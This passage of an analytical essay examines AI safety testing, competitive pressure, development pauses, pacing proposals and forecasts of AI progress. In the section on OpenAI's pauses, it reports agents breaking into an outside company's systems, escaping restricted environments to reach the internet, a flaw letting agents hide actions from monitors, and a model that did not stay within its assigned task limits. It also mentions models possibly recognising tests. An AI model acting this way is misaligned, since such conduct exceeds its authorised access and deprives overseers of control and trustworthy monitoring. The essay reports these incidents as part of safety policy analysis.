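Much depends on where Anthropic's staff, chips and money would otherwise have gone. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. If Anthropic's founders would have stayed at OpenAI and its investors would have funded OpenAI instead, Anthropic's founding may have added competition without adding many resources. If Anthropic attracted money and researchers that frontier AI would not otherwise have had, it increased the resources for capability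 research as well as for safety.

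## How do leading releases affect safety practice and attempts to slow down?

Companies test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before deciding which safeguards a model needs. Thorough tests take weeks, so no company can run them continuously. Companies therefore have to assume that a model won't go from harmless to dangerous between tests. This assumption is safer if abilities improve steadily than if they jump.

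### How far can a model get between tests?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so a training run that is twice as efficient counts double. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed the three-month limit to six months' worth of improvements in post-training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar rules, with a twofold threshold at OpenAI and a sixfold one at Google DeepMind.

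Such rules work only with a safety margin. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous at 120 points on some index and raises the alarm at 110. The index has been rising 15 points a year, and the latest model scored just under 110, so nobody acted. The table shows where the next test would find it:

| Progress until the next test | Tests every six months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 117.5 | 111.25 |
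| Old trend plus a 7-point jump | 124.5 | 118.25 |
| Doubled rate, no jump | 125 | 112.5 |

The margin is sufficient only if it exceeds the yearly rate of progress times the years between tests, plus the largest jump. Monthly testing is frequent enough to handle the doubled rate, but no testing schedule protects against a 12-point jump, because the jump is larger than the margin.

On the ECI, no record since o1-mini has beaten the previous one by more than 6.6 points, so a 10-point margin with monthly tests would have been enough. But companies worry about particular skills, and a single skill can improve more abruptly than an average across many.

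Triggers based on computing power can also miss gains in ability made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that computing power is an increasingly unreliable proxy for ability, partly because tools such as web search make a model more capable after training. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o, and the full o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. A trigger based on pretraining would have missed the improvement over GPT-4o, and one based on a six-month interval could have missed it too.

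Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied instead on regular Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards together, and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to build. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to go further and have companies assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Two of OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 involved models still in testing or research, so a check just before launch would have come too late.

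Testing more often also requires tests that can still rule out danger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on the risk a model poses. A low score on a hard test can support such a limit. Once models pass the test, it no longer supports the limit, so the company has to find a harder test or rely on its safeguards.

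### Less time to test

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it had no close rival. Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

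The GPT-4o launch has a clearer link to a competitor. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

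Safety documentation can also lag behind a launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ECI for 22 days in the spring of 2025, and Google published the model's safety documentation about three weeks after launch.

None of these models caused a catastrophe, and automation makes some tests faster. But automation can't replace people spending weeks probing a model for abilities that nobody thought to test for. Testers found some of GPT-4's abilities this way.

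### When a rival's release loosens the rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The case for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Critics object that the least careful company could then lower the standard for everyone.

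Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm, a concern that applies even if progress is smooth.

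A condition that requires a significant lead will rarely be met if public scores are used to measure the lead. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 3 points on the ECI, a gap worth less than three months of progress. One launch can erase a lead of that size. An unreleased model might put a company further ahead, but then outsiders can't tell whether the condition is met. Safety also depends on the size of the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

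Competition can also spread good safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

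Amodei admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the speedup, because Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence while its own safety standards are still far too low.

### Did OpenAI lose ground by pausing?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's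 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

The September pause produced some safety work. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.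 OpenAI told the two groups it had patched its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

GPT-6 Astra led the ECI by 2 points when it came out in early September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a different index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It scored about 62 points, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's flagship had therefore fallen behind Anthropic's and Google's before the new version came out.

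A model's ranking depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of commercially valuable work but found it weak at software engineering.

OpenAI thus stayed near the front, but its pauses were too short to show that a developer can slow down without falling far behind. At 14 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress amounts to 0.4 points. Adding the two weeks in August brings the total to about one point, which is less than the error in a single score. The August pause also covered only some training.

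Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because it went almost eleven weeks without a new flagship. But in the meantime it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which one reviewer found comparable to the existing flagship. It could also apply what it had learned from the cancelled model to the next one. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates as a "high" risk for AI self-improvement. The cancellation delayed the release of a more capable flagship only briefly.

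Nobody knows where OpenAI would have stood without the pauses. It also stopped only after its models had broken out of their limits, when stopping was easier to justify than it would have been before anything had gone wrong.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). In a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

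At the frontier's usual pace, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 ECI points. At the 29 points a year that one reader took from METR's chart of Anthropic's progress, it amounts to about 3.3 points on the company's own index. Anthropic probably loses less than this, because it can keep improving its existing base models. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

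Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. This supports the claim that there was a delay, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The filing also means that the decision was at least five weeks old when the announcement made headlines.

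Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so. OpenAI had the best public model throughout that period. But Anthropic did not delay its research, and its staff could use Mythos in the meantime. Holding back a finished model gives society more time to prepare for it, but doesn't necessarily slow the development of the next one.

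### What should a shared limit measure?

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast developers raise model capability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes it from a pause, because developers could go faster or slower depending on how well institutions were coping. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November he turned this into five principles for US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

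The speed limit would be a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted 14 days voluntarily, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Researchers could still use older models during the wait. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, waiting *w* days therefore costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If a new model speeds up research by 10%, waiting 14 days to use it delays a company's research by 1.3 days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 8. If the model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The waiting rule therefore causes little delay while models improve in small steps, and it slows a company most after a jump in a model's usefulness for research.

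Pachocki, who published OpenAI's loss figures, proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example he gives of a milestone, according to the Free Press Journal, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models learn to recognise tests. He also thinks AI will help with safety research, but not enough for it to keep up with pretraining.

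OpenAI can't say which abilities will appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, so it is unclear where the first limit should be. There is also little time to decide. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the rate METR measured for 2026, it would drop from 0.732, the loss of November's unreleased model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 seven weeks later.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers can also manipulate loss. A limit on pretraining could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has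 evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Some of Anthropic's test results fit this last concern. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. Larger base models may be safer, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That supports Pachocki's reason for limiting pretraining.

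Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall ability after training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but developers would learn the first two mostly after building the model. Loss is available during the training run, when a company can still stop. It would make sense to use loss as an early warning and the other measures to decide how a company may use the finished model. Pachocki had already called for "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than some headlines suggested.

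### Collusion, outsiders and verification

An agreement among competitors to slow down raises the suspicion that they are protecting their profits. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the chief executives' public agreement in September a cartel. The companies kept launching models and cutting prices afterwards, which doesn't look like cartel behaviour. But companies could compete on price and still collude to limit research.

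Good intentions might not protect AI companies in court if they agree on limits with rivals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety. A company that sets its own limit takes less legal risk than one that agrees on a limit with rivals, and a law would largely avoid this risk. Amodei wants a law partly because he thinks nothing else would make every company comply.

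Some developers would stay out of any voluntary deal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that no other company was reported to have agreed to Pachocki's limits when he proposed them. Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models may have little reason to join.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would help Chinese companies less than people think. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would reduce the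 lead, though probably not eliminate it.

Even a 14-month lead may be too short for those who want the longest slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

Every proposal also needs someone to check compliance. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, and an evaluator inside a company could measure a model's loss on a text the company had never seen. The waiting period is harder to check, because safety work is exempt and the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, accepts that there would need to be a way to verify the waiting period, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit'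 On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded evaluators, who could do some of this checking. Mowshowitz finds that neither company has yet given them the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate policy for its own decisions.

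## Which model of progress has forecast better?

Developers would have to agree on a capability limit before the models it covers exist, so any limit depends on a forecast. If the forecast assumes the wrong rate of progress, its error grows every month. If it misses a change in that rate, it is accurate until the change, and then its error grows. If it misses a jump, it is off by the same amount from that release onward. Most recorded forecasting errors came from a wrong rate or an outdated starting point.

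### A trend line that stopped just before o1

Ho and colleagues tested how well a steady trend would have forecast record scores after reasoning models arrived. They fitted a straight line to the records up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. Its forecasts were slightly too low. They call this cutoff "in some sense maximally pessimistic" because they chose it to fall just before the first reasoning models, and reasoning models set all the later records.

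Other reasonable forecasts would have missed by more. A forecast that continued the rate before April 2024, 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's fit, would have been nearly 10 points too low when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. That is more than a year of progress at that rate. The forecast would have missed because progress sped up, perhaps with a jump as well. If the frontier jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 and also sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, the jump caused 70% of the error after three months but only 37% after a year.

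Ho and colleagues also simulated how soon an analyst could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months, but the same method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed. If a doubling had a 20% chance beforehand and the method never missed a real one, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%. On the real scores, the method estimated the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, just under its threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm.

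### What people expected, and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) to forecast AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the later results on four AI tests, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

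Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, and even the group medians did not clearly beat it. This favours extrapolation, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities outside AI, which suit such a formula.

Later surveys had mixed results. The first six rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The last two rows come from the institute's expert panel.

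| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, computer use, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
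| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The Cybench forecast assumed too slow a rate of progress. Epoch AI found that many forecasters had reasoned that the test was hard, without extending its past scores. The SWE-bench forecast assumed too fast a rate. Some forecasters expected scores to keep climbing steeply until they neared the ceiling, but the climb slowed before then.

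The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure and also underestimated growth. The survey gave people a figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on August 2024 data, although the year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The programming forecast looks like the worst miss. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected scores to reach 33% at the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 had already reached that score. However, the test is small. One reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the previous leaders had solved one, and together they had solved three. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

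The time-horizon forecast was probably too slow as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April. Reaching the forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would require one doubling every 216 days, slower even than METR's long-run trend for the 50% horizon. At the 89-day pace METR had measured since 2024, the figure would reach about 11 hours. The baseline was also out of date, and if Mythos Preview was a jump, forecasters missed that too. Anthropic had already announced the model, but METR did not publish its result, 3 hours and 6 minutes, until 8 May.

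### How fast is a scenario coming true?

These experts were mostly too cautious, but *AI 2027* was too bold. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to 70–90%. The rise does not show that AI sped up, because the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

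The errors have several causes:

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The rate was too fast. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%.
- **Time horizon.** The group had published a graph with a mistake in it. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version.
- **AI's help with research.** The starting point was too high. The AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before METR's trial of AI coding tools, which found that they slowed experienced programmers down.
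- **The leader's margin.** The scenario put its leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of the others. The group now estimates 0 to 2 months for the top American companies.

If the scenario's starting value is too high, the grade can miss real progress. Suppose the scenario had AI speeding up research by 30% in early 2025 and 60% by December, while the true figures were 10% and 30%. The true speed-up tripled, but only to the scenario's starting value, so the measured pace is zero.

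The grade also does not measure how well the scenario's writers forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman AI programmer in 2030, about three years later than the scenario did. So if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, it would be slower than the scenario predicted but still faster than Lifland expected.

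Ge and colleagues' theory that progress comes in surges that run out has done worse so far than either of the other two models, because the plateau it implied for mid-2026 did not appear.

### Combining a trend, a bend and a jump

A forecaster can combine several models of progress. Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year, with a 20% chance that the rate doubles at a random time in the next 12 months and an independent 30% chance of a 5-point jump. These numbers are illustrative, though they loosely match a record with one bend in the trend and perhaps one jump in four or five years.

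| What happens | Chance | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 15 |
| Jump only | 24% | 20 |
| Doubling only | 14% | 15 to 30 |
| Both | 6% | 20 to 35 |

A doubling adds 7.5 points on average, because on average it happens halfway through the year. The mean gain is therefore

15 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 18 points.

The most likely gain is still 15 points, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 24. The standard deviation is about 4.2 points, from a variance of 0.2 × 15²/3 − 1.5² = 12.75 for the doubling plus 0.3 × 0.7 × 5² = 5.25 for the jump.

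The trend accounts for 15 of the 18 points in the mean, but 71% of the variance comes from the possible doubling. These shares depend on the length of the forecast. The next table assumes that each event's chance grows in proportion to that length, and that each event happens at most once.

| Length of forecast | Mean gain | Variance from doubling | Variance from jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.2 | 12% | 88% |
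| 12 months | 18 | 71% | 29% |
| 24 months | 39 | 93% | 7% |

A company deciding how much margin to leave before its next safety test should worry most about a jump in capabilities, while the main concern for a legislature writing rules for two years ahead should be a change in the rate of progress.

However, the combined forecast would have done badly in September 2024. With the old rate of 8.3 points a year and the same chances, it would have predicted a mean gain of 10.6 points over the next year. The record rose by 20, from 130 to 150. The forecast would have put the chance of a gain that large at only about 1%, because such a gain required a jump as well as a doubling within the first few months.

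The example is too confident because it treats the trend and the scores as exact. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is as much as the possible doubling adds over a year. A usable forecast would have to include error in both the trend and the scores.

### What would count as a "step change"?

Forecasts about a "step change" are hard to grade because people can argue afterwards about whether one happened. FutureSearch makes the term checkable by defining it as an OpenAI model leading on more than half of the major language-model benchmarks at once, for at least four weeks after release. It gives a 10% chance of this by 15 January 2027 and 25% by 15 June 2027. Its median date is 31 March 2028, and its 90th percentile is "never".

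An AI almost certainly wrote this forecast. FutureSearch sells AI-generated forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual method, in which a program guides a model through a long research process. The forecast is undated, but it ranks Gemini 4 Carbon above GPT-6 Astra and treats GPT-6.2 as a rumour. FutureSearch therefore probably produced it between the releases of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2, which TecAdmin dates to 10 and 17 November 2026.

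The definition still needs a fixed list of benchmarks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests from its index, added two and revised three others. A question that relied on "major benchmarks" could change meaning before it is resolved.

The question also needs to specify who runs the tests, at what settings, and whether a tie counts. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62.

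Even with these details settled, the question measures a model's lead over its rivals more than the size of its advance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index but still came second. If Anthropic and Google had released nothing that autumn, a much smaller gain could have put OpenAI first.

The number of strong rivals affects a company's chance of leading on most benchmarks, even if nobody's models improve. Suppose three companies' models are equally good, and chance decides which of them leads on each of nine benchmarks. Each company then has about a 14% chance of leading on five or more. With only two such companies, the chance is 50%. The four-week condition makes success harder still, because even a large jump fails if a rival matches it before the four weeks are over.

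Forecasters could test for a large advance by choosing one edition of an index and publishing its trend line before the launch. They would then predict whether the new model will score at least 5 points above that line, by a margin larger than the error in its score. The result would not depend on whether a rival launched a model the next day.
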